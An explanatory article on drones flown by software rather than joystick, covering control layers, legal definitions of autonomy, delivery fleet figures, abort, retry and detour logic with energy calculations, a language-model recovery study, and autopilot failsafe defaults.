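# Drones that fly without a joystick operator: abort decisions, human supervision and accountability

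## What flying without a joystick operator means

A drone, or uncrewed aircraft, has no pilot on board. Until recently a person on the ground flew most drones by hand, watching the aircraft or its camera picture and moving two sticks on a radio controller. Delivery companies, inspection firms and navies now fly drones whose software chooses every movement from take-off to landing. People still pick the destination, and in most of these operations somebody still watches, although one person may watch dozens of aircraft.

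In aviation law, "operator" means the company or person that runs the flights, whoever holds the controls. In the common case of a pilot who works for a drone company, the company is the operator and the employee is the remote pilot, according to *Regulations on UAS (drone) explained*, a set of answers from the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA. A remote pilot can steer the aircraft or take over its flight from the ground, with a joystick or other commands. A supervisor watches one or more aircraft and can order them to hold, return or land, but does not steer them. Both depend on the command link, the radio, mobile or satellite connection that carries orders to the aircraft and its status back. The link is especially important because most commercial flights go beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), meaning no remote pilot can see the aircraft with the naked eye.

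### The layers that replace the pilot's hands

At the bottom is the flight controller, a small computer that keeps the aircraft level. A drone with four rotors tips over without constant correction, since no two motors push equally hard. The controller measures the aircraft's tilt with gyroscopes and accelerometers hundreds of times a second, subtracts it from the tilt wanted, and changes the motor speeds to shrink the difference. The standard formula is

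u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

where e is the error in tilt, u is the correction to the motors and the three K values are constants that engineers tune for each aircraft. The first term pushes harder the larger the error. The second adds up the error over time and so cancels a steady pull, such as a parcel hanging off-centre, which the first term alone would leave as a permanent lean. The third damps the motion so that the aircraft does not swing past level.

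Tilting also moves the aircraft. A hovering drone that leans by an angle θ while holding its height accelerates sideways at g·tan θ, which is about 1.7 metres per second squared for a lean of 10 degrees. Further control loops around the first one therefore turn a desired position into a desired speed, and a desired speed into a desired lean. Ordinary camera drones already work this way, with the stick setting a speed and the aircraft hovering when the pilot lets go. Pilots stopped balancing the aircraft themselves long ago, so removing the joystick only takes away their choice of where to fly next.

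The local planner, the software that steers round obstacles, makes that choice first. It combines a target a short way ahead with a map of the surroundings built from cameras, radar or laser scanners. It then generates possible paths for the next few seconds, rejects any that pass too close to an obstacle or need a sharper turn than the aircraft can make, and sends the best remaining one to the flight controller. A fraction of a second later it starts again. The range of the sensors limits what the planner can do, because a drone flying at speed v and braking at a rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. *Walmart delivery drones are set to touch down in Los Angeles* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives a top speed of 60 mph (27 metres per second) for the drones of Wing, Alphabet's delivery company. If such a drone braked at 3 metres per second squared, it would need about 120 metres to stop.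 If its sensors first detected a crane at 80 metres, it could not stop in time and the planner would have to steer round the crane.

To avoid other aircraft, which close in much faster than a crane does, a drone carries a detect-and-avoid system of sensors and rules. Amazon's system monitors the airspace and makes its safety decisions in real time, with no person in the loop, according to *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities* (Greenawalt, 2026).

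The mission software sits above the planner, works through the steps of the job and decides what to do next. In an Amazon delivery, the customer chooses a drop point from several marked on an aerial picture of the property, as News 5 Cleveland reported in *Amazon's Prime Air drones are now delivering packages to homes*. The drone flies there, releases the box from around 12 feet up and goes home. For each step, the software needs a condition for continuing and an alternative if that condition fails. It also handles aborts, in which the drone gives up the task or one step of it for a safer action such as returning or landing.

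Military missions add functions to this layer. Leonardo, the Italian defence company, is building an uncrewed helicopter called Proteus for the Royal Navy and plans to add Hivemind, mission software from the US firm Shield AI. InternetUA's *Для автономних місій. Британський безпілотний гелікоптер Proteus отримає нову систему штучного інтелекту* (2026) reports that on other aircraft Hivemind has issued heading, speed and altitude commands, followed waypoints, kept out of forbidden areas and changed route when it detected obstacles. One product can therefore do the work of both the mission software and the local planner, so a buyer has to ask which functions a package covers. To hunt submarines, the software would also have to release sonar buoys, handle their sound data and change the search pattern. Such missions would also need rules for what the software may do alone and what needs a person's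 authorisation, above all where weapons are involved.

The top layer is people. Engineers and managers at the operator set the routes and the operating limits, which are the places, heights, weather and other conditions in which the system may fly. News 5 Cleveland reports that Amazon's drones fly only between sunrise and sunset and only when the weather allows. Supervisors watch during the flight, though how much they can see varies a good deal. Idaho News 6's *Beyond the buzz* says Amazon employees monitor the drones' flight paths, but Fox 10 Phoenix's *Inside Amazon's Tolleson drone delivery fleet during the holiday rush* reports the company's assurance that no one watches a live feed from the cameras, which Amazon presents as a privacy protection. It probably also means that monitors work from positions and alerts, and cannot see a washing line that the drone's sensors have missed.

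The layers also differ in speed. The flight controller makes corrections within hundredths of a second and the planner within tenths, while a person needs several seconds to notice a problem, understand it and send an order. A supervisor can therefore change the mission but is too slow to take over from the planner just before a collision.

### Four arrangements of people and aircraft

Drone operations differ mainly in how much of this work a person can take back.

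| Arrangement | What chooses the movements | What a person can do in flight | Autonomous under EU and UK law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by joystick | The remote pilot; the flight controller keeps the balance | Steer throughout | No |
| One supervisor per aircraft | Software | Watch continuously; order a hold, return or landing | No |
| One supervisor for many aircraft | Software | Respond to alerts; give the same orders to one or a few aircraft at a time | No |
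| No person able to intervene | Software | Nothing until the flight ends | Yes |

The rows correspond roughly to a scale that JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators, published in 2023. *Aviation Autonomy* (2024), a consultation by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes the scale. At levels 0 to 2 the human is in control and the machine gives no help, supplies information, or reduces the workload, for instance by warning of a conflict and advising how to avoid it. From level 3 the machine is in control. At level 3 a person must monitor it and intervene as required. At level 4 the person no longer has to watch in real time, but the machine raises an alert and the person may then step in. At level 5 nobody can intervene in real time, either for practical reasons or because the designers excluded it.

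Going from one aircraft per supervisor to many usually means going from level 3 to level 4, since nobody can watch fifty aircraft continuously. The Law Commission uses the term "multiple simultaneous operation" for one person being in charge of several drones in the air at once.

JARUS grades each function of a drone separately. The same drone can keep its balance at level 5, follow its route at level 4 and wait for a person's approval before it releases a load. Separate grades help engineers but are awkward for legislators because, as the Law Commission points out, the law has to consider the aircraft and its supporting systems as a whole.

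### The legal meaning of "autonomous"

EU Regulation 2019/947 contains the rules for operating drones in Europe. In the May 2025 consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's law database, Article 2(17) defines an autonomous operation as one during which the aircraft "operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene". The UK kept the same definition after it left the EU. A flight is therefore not autonomous if the remote pilot could have intervened, even if they touched nothing from take-off to landing.

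UK guidance narrows the term further. The Civil Aviation Authority's *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions* excludes flights that follow pre-programmed instructions while the remote pilot can still intervene. It also excludes pre-programmed emergency procedures, such as the automatic return of a drone that has lost its command link. Engineers call such a preset response to a detected fault a failsafe. If a drone photographing a power line loses its link and flies home for ten minutes with nobody able to control it, the lost link does not make the operation autonomous under the guidance. A flight that the operator planned from the start without any link appears to be autonomous.

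The UK rules that the Law Commission quotes define a remote pilot to include anyone who monitors an aircraft flying automatically and remains able to "intervene and change its course at any time". A supervisor who can order a drone home is therefore probably a remote pilot in law, even without ever steering it, although "at any time" is difficult to apply to one person supervising a large fleet. The Law Commission concedes that the line between remotely piloted and autonomous aircraft can be hard to draw in practice, because any safe remotely piloted aircraft must be able to fly on its own when its connection fails.

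EASA's public explanation uses a different test. It describes an autonomous drone as one that can fly safely without a pilot's intervention, using artificial intelligence to handle unforeseen emergencies, and an automatic drone as one that flies a route fixed in advance and needs a remote pilot to deal with surprises. The two tests can conflict. A crude drone on a fixed route with no command link is autonomous under article 2(17), though it can handle nothing unforeseen, while a very capable drone with a supervisor able to intervene is not. The regulation is the binding text. The label matters because, according to EASA, autonomous drones are not allowed in the "open" category, which is for low-risk flights that need no prior permission. They are allowed in the "specific" category, where the operator must first obtain an authorisation based on a risk assessment, and in the "certified" category,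 where the rules resemble those for crewed aviation.

Most flights that companies advertise as autonomous do not meet this standard. The US delivery company Zipline (2026) announced in July that every one of its flights is "fully autonomous". Two months earlier, in slides for an International Civil Aviation Organization event, Zipline (2026) had listed a ratio of one remote pilot in command to 100 aircraft among its key approvals. Both statements can be true only if "autonomous" means that software does the flying. The European definition excludes flights in which a pilot in command can intervene, although article 2(17) has no force in the United States, where about 70 per cent of Zipline's flights take place. Amazon calls its drones "highly autonomous" and uses flight monitors; whether its flights would meet the definition depends on what those monitors can order a drone to do. The Royal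 Navy (2026) described Proteus as the UK's first truly autonomous full-size helicopter in its account of the aircraft's first flight, which test pilots on the ground supervised throughout.

### What flies this way in late 2026

The largest published numbers are for parcel and food delivery. Amazon told Mint in November that its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day. It had 11 US sites in August and 19 when News 5 Cleveland visited in November. With 19 sites, that is roughly 300 flights per site per day. The Cleveland site has 20 drones and the one at Tolleson, Arizona, has slightly more. Greenawalt says the company aims to reach nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year. The Los Angeles Times reported that Wing makes thousands of deliveries a day in six US cities and has passed 1 million in total.

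Zipline had completed more than 2.5 million deliveries by July, and its growth has since sped up. Dina (2026) reports in *Zipline nearly triples its value to $21.5bn as Walmart adds 300 sites* that it made more than 1 million deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth alone between January and early November, an average of over 3,200 a day. Walmart has 21 Zipline sites and has agreed to add 300.

Zipline's long record comes largely from an older design. According to Scientific American, the company built its worldwide network mostly on fixed-wing aircraft, which drop parcels by parachute and serve a radius of 72 miles. The newer short-range model delivers within about 10 miles, hovering while it lowers its load. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, so it circles when ordered to hold. Experience with one design therefore carries over only partly to the other.

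These figures all come from the companies, and they cover deliveries and miles but not how often a person on the ground had to step in. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* notes that the companies are expanding ahead of Part 108, the US rule meant for such flights.

Inspection drones work from a dock, a weatherproof box at a solar farm, substation or refinery. The lid opens on a schedule or after an alarm, and the drone flies a stored route, takes its pictures and lands to recharge. A supervisor watches from a control room that may be in another city. Official figures combine these inspections with other kinds of flights. BEYOND, a trial programme of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), covers inspection, delivery and public safety. Its first phase, which began in 2020, included more than 70,000 flights, over 48,000 of them beyond visual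 line of sight, according to ExecutiveGov. Amazon now makes as many flights in about twelve days.

Large uncrewed helicopters are far behind. Proteus, which weighs about three tonnes and can carry one tonne, had flown once by July 2026, according to *Leonardo Proteus Development Contract Extended* (Greet, 2026). Leonardo said the helicopter "only needed to fly once" because much of the development can happen in a virtual environment. Leonardo Helicopters' *Proteus* reports that in May 2025 the company showed the Navy a simulated version that flies to set objectives. Shephard's *Leonardo details Proteus's path to autonomous anti-submarine missions for the Royal Navy* reported in November 2026 that Leonardo was evaluating Hivemind in a digital twin, a detailed computer model of the helicopter. Fully autonomous submarine hunts are still only planned, and the evidence for them so far comes almost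 entirely from simulation.

When a drone is flown by joystick, the pilot decides when to abort the flight, is able to do it, and is accountable for the result. Software splits that role among several people, many of them nowhere near the flight. Who decides to stop if an engineer wrote the rule months ago and the mission software applies it over a particular back garden? Who can still intervene if one person is supervising 100 aircraft and the command link to one of them fails? Who is accountable when a drone hits a cable and comes down on a neighbour's garage, as one of Amazon's did in Michigan in November?

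## Choosing to wait, retry, detour or abort when the route is blocked

A pilot who met a crane on the way to a customer would hover, look at it, and then fly around it or go home. When software flies the drone, an engineer must decide months earlier how it will respond to every crane, parked van and sudden storm, and write those responses down as an ordered list. The engineer must also set numerical limits for each response, such as how long the drone may wait, how many times it may retry, and how much charge it must have left to do either.

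A drone usually tries the responses that disrupt the mission least first. The local planner tries to steer round the obstacle, which takes seconds. If it finds no way through, the drone waits and then retries. If that fails too, the mission software looks for a different route to the same destination. The last option is to abort, by returning to base, diverting to another landing place or landing close to where the drone is. Low charge or a supervisor's order can make the drone abort at any stage.

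An abort also has to be final. *AeroDaaS* (Astu, Raj and colleagues, 2026), a software platform for programming drones, distinguishes a mission update from a mission abort. An update lets the drone leave its route to deal with an event and then resume, while an abort clears the remaining waypoints so the drone cannot go back to them. Otherwise, a drone that turned for home because gusts made the drop unsafe might head out again when the wind fell, with less charge than the original plan assumed.

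### What blocks the way, and for how long

The software can learn of a blockage from a map, the drone's own sensors or a message, and it relies mostly on maps. Before a flight, Amazon's planning system builds a detailed model of the area and draws paths that avoid known buildings, bridges and power lines. Wing (2022) described a similar survey that used satellite images and local-government data on property boundaries and power lines. The drone's sensors have to find cranes, scaffolding and parked lorries that appear after the survey.

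Sensors detect some obstacles much more easily than others. Wingtra, a drone maker, tells customers that its obstacle-avoidance system will probably detect buildings, cranes and towers but will probably miss wires and vegetation. A missed cable is worse than a detected obstacle because the planner treats the route as clear, and the drone flies on instead of waiting, retrying, detouring or aborting. Protection against cables therefore depends on mapping them and keeping a wide margin.

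After detecting a blockage, the software has to estimate how long it will last, and the type of obstacle is the best clue.

| What blocks the way | How the software can learn of it | Usual duration | Sensible first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, pet or car at the drop point | Cameras and radar on the drone | Minutes | Wait, or use another spot in the same yard |
| Crane | Sensors at close range; a map, if somebody has updated it | Weeks or months | Fly round it and close that stretch to the whole fleet |
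| Thin cable | Usually only a map | Years | Keep routes and drop points well away |
| New no-fly zone | A message from the ground | Until the stated end | Replan the route |
| Storm front | An updated forecast | Hours | Replan, or return |

Often the software cannot classify the object blocking the route. It then has to use what happens while the drone waits to infer how long the blockage will last, so the limits on waiting and retrying are important.

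### Recognising a stuck aircraft

Local detours usually work, but a local planner plans only a few seconds ahead and can trap the aircraft. For example, a courtyard might be open on the near side, with the customer's house behind its back wall. The drone flies in, meets the back wall, slides left, meets the side wall and turns towards the house again. Each movement is safe, but the drone could repeat them until the battery ran down.

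A progress check can detect a drone that keeps moving without getting closer to its destination. The software records the shortest remaining distance the drone has reached, measured along the planned route. Each time the drone improves on that distance by a set margin, say 2 metres, a clock restarts. If the clock reaches its limit, the software treats the drone as stuck. Speed is a poor test because a drone trapped in a courtyard can keep moving. Straight-line distance is also unreliable because a good detour round a long building can take the drone further from its destination for a while. The clock must pause when the drone waits on purpose, so that the software doesn't count the wait as a failure.

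*Selective Agentic Recovery for UAV Autonomy with a Persistent Mission Runtime* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the thresholds of one such rule, written by hand for a small drone in simulation. If an obstacle ahead is closer than 0.8 to 1.2 metres, depending on how cautious the settings are, the drone tries to steer round it. After 5 seconds without progress, or three failed attempts to steer round, the software requests outside help while the drone carries on. After 10 seconds, or five failed attempts, the software stops and waits for the answer. After 15 seconds with no help available, the drone holds its position. These distances suit a drone flying slowly a few metres from a wall. A delivery drone that needs over 100 metres to stop would have to react much earlier.

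Retries need their own limit because recovery behaviours can trigger each other in a loop. When the progress check declares the drone stuck, it triggers a retry, which restarts the check's timer. If the drone is still stuck when the timer runs out, the check triggers another retry, and this can repeat indefinitely even though each rule works as designed. A counter that retries don't reset breaks the loop. After three failed attempts at the same obstacle, for example, the software marks that stretch of the route as closed and moves to the next response on the list. Without that mark, a planner with two detours could keep alternating between them even after finding both blocked.

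A cooldown is a minimum time between attempts, which gives the route a chance to clear. Without one, a drone might use up three retries in ten seconds in front of the same unloading van.

### The energy rule and a worked example

Every response on the list uses charge, and the battery also has to bring the aircraft home. The rule is to continue only if

charge left ≥ energy for the rest of the task + energy to fly home from where the task ends + reserve

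A hypothetical drone has 200 watt-hours (Wh) left when an obstacle stops it 4 km from base and 1 km short of the customer. Flying uses 20 Wh per km, hovering uses 10 Wh per minute, and the operator keeps 40 Wh in reserve. The last kilometre would take 20 Wh and the 5 km flight back to base 100 Wh, so finishing the trip with the reserve intact requires 160 Wh. That leaves 40 Wh, enough for four one-minute waits.

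If the obstacle has a 30% chance of clearing in any given minute, the chance that it is still there after four minutes is 0.7⁴, or 24%. A drone that waits up to four minutes therefore gets through 76% of the time. It hovers for about two and a half minutes on average, because the obstacle often clears early.

The drone should leave after four minutes, even though it could safely hover for longer. Flying home from its current position takes only 80 Wh plus the reserve, so a rule that checked only whether the drone could still get back would let it hover for eight minutes. During the last four, it could no longer finish the delivery even if the obstacle cleared. The software has to check both whether the drone can finish the delivery and whether it can get home.

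The same 40 Wh is enough for a detour that adds 2 km to the whole trip, but each minute of waiting shortens that by half a kilometre. If the obstacle also blocks the way home, the drone has to fly the detour twice, so it can add at most 1 km each way. Because waiting reduces the possible detour, there is good reason to look for a way round first when the software cannot estimate how long a blockage will last.

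Small omissions quickly use up the margin. If lowering the parcel takes a minute of hovering, the drone has enough energy for only three waits, and the chance of success falls to 66%. Wind matters more. If the drone draws the same power in forward flight as in a hover, these figures mean that it flies at 30 km/h. With a light breeze of 10 km/h blowing from the base towards the customer, the last kilometre takes only 15 Wh, but the flight home at 20 km/h over the ground takes 30 Wh per km, or 150 Wh. With the reserve, the total is 205 Wh, so the drone has to turn back at once without waiting.

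A fixed battery cut-off cannot replace this calculation. The hand-written rule of Park and colleagues triggers an emergency response below 20% charge, which is adequate in a small test area. If the hypothetical drone's full battery held 300 Wh, 20% would be 60 Wh, enough for 3 km with nothing in reserve. The rule would therefore trigger long after a drone 5 km from home had too little charge to return.

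The 76% also assumes that the obstacle is temporary. If the software cannot tell a lorry from a crane and the two are equally likely, four waits succeed only 38% of the time. Each failed wait also makes a crane more likely. After two failed waits, the probability that the obstacle is a lorry has fallen from 50% to 33%, and the chance that the way will clear in the next minute is about 10%. After four, that chance is below 6%.

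Waiting and retrying waste energy when a crane blocks the route, and they are dangerous when the obstacle is a cable that the sensors cannot detect. Suppose a dog in the yard interrupts the first drop, and each approach carries a 5% risk of touching an undetected cable nearby. One approach and four retries bring the total risk to 23%. Repetition helps only when the attempts can fail for different reasons. In *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems*, Gaiewski, Vecherin and colleagues (2026) make this point about drones that survey hostile territory. Sending several aircraft one after another along the same best route does not improve the odds, because the defences will already be set up for that route. The losses can be treated as independent only if the routes differ enough.

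The record of a failed attempt has to reach the rest of the fleet. In October 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other (DroneXL, 2026). The second flight was in effect a retry of the first.

### Asking a language model for help

A drone in a dead end has to move away from its destination before it can get closer, and simple planners handle that badly. Park and colleagues tested whether a language model could help. In their system, Persistent Mission Runtime, local software does all the flying and consults a remote model only when the drone appears stuck.

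The local software is a small neural network, trained by trial and error in simulation, that picks movements such as heading for the goal, steering round an obstacle or holding still. When the system requests help, it sends the model a short summary of the drone's position, its lack of progress and its surroundings. The model must choose from a preset menu: continue, resume or realign with the goal, attempt a local repair, hold and check, home in on the target, fall back to a safe behaviour, or abort if conditions are unsafe. It cannot send speeds, headings or motor commands. Local software then checks that the answer is in the right format and on the menu, verifies it against the drone's current state and passes it through a safety filter before converting it into movements. If the answer fails a check or arrives too late, the drone continues under local control or holds.

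Park and colleagues concentrate on when to ask. Each call takes four to five seconds and costs money, and sometimes the call fails. To train their trigger they took logged moments from simulated flights and compared the next five steps with and without the model's help. They scored the option of asking as

U = progress gained − 0.10·tokens − 0.05·delay − 0.15·(safety filter stepped in) − 0.05·(local planner failed)

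where tokens are the units of text by which model use is measured. A moment counted as worth a call if this score beat that of carrying on alone. From 651 such moments they fitted a simple weighted sum of 18 inputs, including the time without progress, the obstacle risk, the charge left and the time since the last call. The sum becomes a score between 0 and 1. The system asks if the score reaches 0.997 or if a fixed rule finds the drone both blocked and making no progress. Even then, it asks only if the call budget and the cooldown allow it and the drone is not already close to its goal.

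The main experiment had 400 simulated flights, ten for each combination of eight scenarios and five policies for calling the model. Four scenarios were ordinary, such as open space or a few static obstacles. The other four were hard, with dead ends and cluttered passages. A flight succeeded if the drone finished within 1 metre of the goal without a collision, height violation or failed call to the model.

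| When the drone consults the model | Ordinary scenarios: successes out of 40 | Hard scenarios: successes out of 40 | Calls per hard flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 35 | 2 | 0 |
| Once per flight | 39 | 30 | 1.0 |
| At regular intervals | 34 | 25 | 3.0 |
| When hand-written triggers fire | 37 | 39 | 1.2 |
| When the learned trigger fires | 40 | 38 | 1.0 |

Asking at the right moment worked better than asking often. The drones that called at regular intervals made three times as many calls as those with the learned trigger and succeeded much less often in the hard scenarios. This is partly because 23 of the 462 calls across all the policies failed, and under the scoring rule a flight with a failed call counts as a failure.

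In the hard scenarios, the learned trigger succeeded on one fewer flight than the hand-written one, a difference too small to be meaningful with 40 flights each. Its advantage was making fewer calls, about 17% fewer in the hard scenarios and 0.15 per flight against 1.2 in the ordinary ones. When Park and colleagues held the hand-written trigger to about the same number of calls in the hard scenarios, it still succeeded 37 times.

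The learned trigger is also sensitive to its threshold. In a separate check on 30 hard flights, the score triggered a call in 18 with the threshold at 0.997 and in none at 0.998. Of 40 hard flights, 25 succeeded using the score without the fixed rule and 16 using the fixed rule without the score, so the result depends on combining them. An operator who has to explain the system to a regulator would do better to start with the hand-written rule, because anyone can read its conditions and test them one by one.

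The increase from 2 successes to 38 is large, but it is weak evidence of how much a language model would add to a good commercial drone, because the comparison was with one particular local controller, and a weak one. In a separate check, that controller finished 30 of 30 flights in the training world on which the multi-obstacle scenario is based. In the main experiment it finished at most 2 of 10 flights in that scenario, since it succeeded only twice across all the hard scenarios. The study also didn't test a policy that detects a stuck drone and picks a recovery action by a written rule, without a model. All four successful policies call the model, so the experiment compares ways of deciding when to ask it but doesn't show whether a model is needed to choose the recovery action.

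Another gap in the benchmark matters more for aborts. It counted only reaching the goal as success and gave no credit for correctly giving up. With the learned trigger, the drone reached the goal in at least nine of ten runs of every scenario, so a way through always existed. A system tuned on this benchmark could be too persistent over a real street.

Park and colleagues also flew a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadcopter, through a blocked layout with the system running on a laptop. The local software alone failed in all ten trials. With the learned trigger, the drone succeeded in all ten, with one call per trial and no safety events. The tests were very small in scale, and the failed flights ended on average 1.16 metres from the goal, just outside the 1-metre limit for success. Still, the trials show that the chain from model to menu to checks to movement works on a physical aircraft. Park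 and colleagues leave wind, outdoor sensing and larger drones to future work. An operator would also have to plan for the drone getting stuck while the link to the model is down, when it can use only the local fallback.

### Replanning the whole route

When neither waiting nor a detour will work, the mission software has to find a new route from the drone's current position with its remaining charge. *Adaptive Long-range UAV Flight Planning using Monte Carlo Search Trees* (Dong, Kernot and Liao-McPherson, 2026) describes a planner for this, tested in simulation on a medical flight between two hospitals near Vancouver. The aircraft was a 35 kg fixed-wing drone that cruises at 25 metres per second and can fly for about two and a half hours.

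The planner grows a tree of possible routes. Starting from the aircraft's position, it picks a waypoint 5 km ahead in one of 12 directions and simulates the flight there, including wind, terrain and battery use. It discards any leg that enters a forbidden area and adds further waypoints to the rest. From the last waypoint it simulates the flight on to the hospital. The score is the charge left on arrival, or zero if the drone does not get there. The planner then repeats this many times, choosing at each fork the branch with the highest value of

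average score + 0.45·√(visits to the fork / visits to the branch)

The first term favours branches that have done well, and the second sends some of the search into branches that it has hardly tried.

Under one of the two wind patterns tested, the planner that scored routes by charge instead of distance chose a route 20% longer than a shortest-path planner's, but the drone arrived with 80.7% of its battery instead of 74.6%. The longer route used the wind and avoided climbing over mountains. An energy rule based on distance alone would have wrongly favoured the shorter route.

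In the storm test the drone took off with no storm in its forecast. At 300 seconds an update showed a front sweeping inland at 90 km/h, the same as the drone's airspeed, and closing the airspace behind it. The planner works on the next stage while the aircraft flies to its current waypoint, so it has as long to compute as that leg takes. It discarded its old tree and started again from the current position. By 382 seconds, when the aircraft had flown about 2 km since the warning, the planner had a route that avoided the front. Later rounds improved the route until the expected charge on arrival was close to its value before the storm. An operator using such a planner would need to know that the drone can safely fly its old route for at least those 82 seconds.

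Dong and colleagues tested their planner on one storm and did not run the rival planners on it, so the test shows that replanning in flight is feasible but not how the methods compare. On an eight-core 4 GHz desktop processor, the first full plan took 14 to 15 minutes to converge, and small drones carry less computing power. The planner also has no option to return home. Its only goal is the hospital, and its only energy condition is that the battery must not run out. An operator would have to add an energy reserve and a way to choose between continuing and returning.

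The MQ-72C, an uncrewed cargo version of Airbus's Lakota helicopter, has done something similar in real flight. Defense Daily's *Airbus Demos Unmanned Lakota For Army* reports that Airbus demonstrated it to the US Army in Huntsville, Alabama, in early October 2026. According to TechRadar's *Autonomously commanded from up to 70 miles away*, a restricted area appeared during one exercise while the helicopter was in the air, and its Hivemind software worked out a route round it. A safety pilot was on board for all five demonstration flights and, according to Airbus, never had to take over.

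The test only required the software to replan correctly, because a no-fly zone reaches the aircraft as data with exact edges. The software did not have to detect anything or judge how long the blockage would last. Replanning is still useful, since authorities can close airspace at short notice. Detecting a real obstacle is a separate skill, which Near Earth Autonomy, a US company that is converting Black Hawk helicopters to fly without a crew, tested on 19 November. Its aircraft used a long-range laser scanner to detect obstacles and adjust its path, according to AVweb's *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance*. During the same exercise, people on the ground more than 45 nautical miles (83 km) away ordered it to hold.

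More than one team may be able to give orders of this kind, so the software needs a rule for whose order counts if one team orders a hold while another orders a return. Seapower Magazine's *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities During Latest Autonomous Flight Test* (2026) reports that in September, a group more than 20 km from the main test team took control of the MQ-72C with a tablet, commanded a series of autonomous manoeuvres and handed control back.

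### Refusing a drop, repeating it, or landing elsewhere

Most aborts in parcel delivery probably have an ordinary cause, such as a car or a dog where the box should go. Zipline's drones do not wait long for the yard to clear. Zipline's *What happens after a drone delivery is aborted*, a help page for customers, lists trees, vehicles and overhead lines in the landing zone, high winds and technical faults as reasons for an abort. The drone takes the order back to the store, where staff put it on the next available aircraft. The system schedules the new attempt automatically. If the spot remains unsafe, Zipline may cancel the order.

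This moves the retry to a new flight, which starts with a full battery and allows more time in which the car may drive off. In the worked example, a second return trip of 10 km uses 200 Wh, compared with 40 Wh for four minutes of waiting, and adds another flight over the neighbourhood. A short wait uses less energy when the obstacle is just passing, but a new flight is more likely to succeed when the obstacle is unknown. Zipline gives no maximum number of attempts. Because each new aircraft starts its own count at zero, retries can loop here too, so attempts have to be limited per order as well as per drone.

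Amazon's drone checks for people, pets, vehicles and other obstacles before it releases the box, according to the company's customer guide. If the delivery or landing spot is not clear, the drone searches for another nearby in real time rather than relying only on stored maps, according to Amazon's account of precautionary landings. Customers whose delivery fails receive a notice with the reason, Chain Store Age reports. Wing identifies alternatives in advance, using survey software that looks for level patches the size of a picnic blanket at each address and may find several in one yard. This helps because the survey can check each patch for nearby cables that the drone might miss on the day.

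All of these checks depend on somebody having thought of the hazard. Under a delivery manual posted under the name of DroneUp, another US delivery company, a remote pilot checks the video for people, cars, animals, trees, pools or buildings within 16 feet of the drop point, and orders the drone home if something blocks the descent. Amazon's list for customers does not mention water, although "other obstacles" may include it. In August one of its drones delivered a package into a swimming pool in Richmond, Texas, the second such case within a year, according to DroneXL. From a few metres up, a pool looks flat and free of obstacles. Anyone judging a delivery service should ask for the full list of conditions that stop a drop and the number of drops each has stopped. The companies' public accounts do not give those numbers.

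Sometimes the drone cannot get home either, because the weather has closed in behind it or it no longer has enough charge for the distance. It then has to divert to a closer prepared site or land where it can. The choice should come early, while enough charge remains to reach good ground and inspect it. Cargo helicopters also need to inspect the ground on ordinary missions, since they often land at unprepared sites. Airbus and its partners used an earlier test period in Texas to improve obstacle sensing in landing zones, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Airbus, Shield AI and partners complete autonomous H145 flight tests*. The Black Hawk in Tennessee checked rough landing areas for slopes and other hazards.

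Amazon and Wing have opposite ideas of good landing ground. Amazon's drone changes from forward flight to a hover along its planned route, descends slowly and uses cameras and radar to look for a place without people, animals, buildings, poles, vehicles or awkward vegetation. Its navigation system can choose the landing place itself. Wing's drones aim for areas where people and traffic are unlikely, and Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver* gives trees as an example. Weight probably explains the difference. Wing's aircraft is mostly foam and weighs about 12 pounds, while Amazon's weighs 78 pounds empty, by DroneXL's figures. A foam drone caught in a tree is a nuisance, but an aircraft as heavy as Amazon's could break branches and fall through them. The right last resort therefore depends on the aircraft, so an operator that changes its drone has to rewrite this part of the list.

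## Handling lost links, failed sensors and other aircraft

The software usually has time to compare its options when a route is blocked, but it may have none when the radio dies or a motor stops, so engineers choose a failsafe for each fault before the aircraft flies. The failsafes and settings for two open-source autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot, are public, and both leave many of the decisions to the operator.

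PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists the responses to a fault in order of increasing severity: ignore it, warn, hold, return, land, stop the motors, terminate the flight. Termination turns off the flight controls and moves every output to a preset position, which can release a parachute. If several faults occur together, the drone takes the most severe of their responses. For most faults, it first holds, for five seconds by default, so that someone on the ground can override the response.

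The defaults below come from PX4's *Parameter Reference* for version 1.16.

| Fault | Usual responses | What PX4 does if nobody changes the settings |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-station link lost | Continue, hold, return or land | Nothing |
| Satellite positioning lost | Land, or descend without a position | Tries to return, then to land, then descends |
| Low battery | Return, then land | Warns at 15%, 7% and 5%; a separate check of flight time can trigger a return |
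| Boundary crossed | Hold, return, land or terminate | Reacts only after the crossing |
| Motor failed | Land, or terminate and open a parachute | Warns; termination is switched off |

### What each fault triggers

PX4 monitors the signal from a stick controller separately from the link to the ground station. If the stick signal stops for half a second, the drone holds and then returns. If the ground-station link fails for ten seconds, the default is to do nothing. A company that flies without joysticks may well switch off stick input, which also disables the stick-signal failsafe. Unless the company changes the ground-station setting, its drones will fly on after the link fails, and nobody will be able to recall them. Flying on can be better, for example when the customer is 500 metres ahead and the base is 5 km behind, but the operator should choose it deliberately.

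According to ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, ArduPilot responds to a lost ground-station link after five seconds by default, and the operator can choose whether the drone continues its mission, returns or lands. When the link comes back, the drone stays in its failsafe until someone switches it out. A six-second dropout can therefore stop a delivery, and a mobile network outage could send every aircraft at a site home at once.

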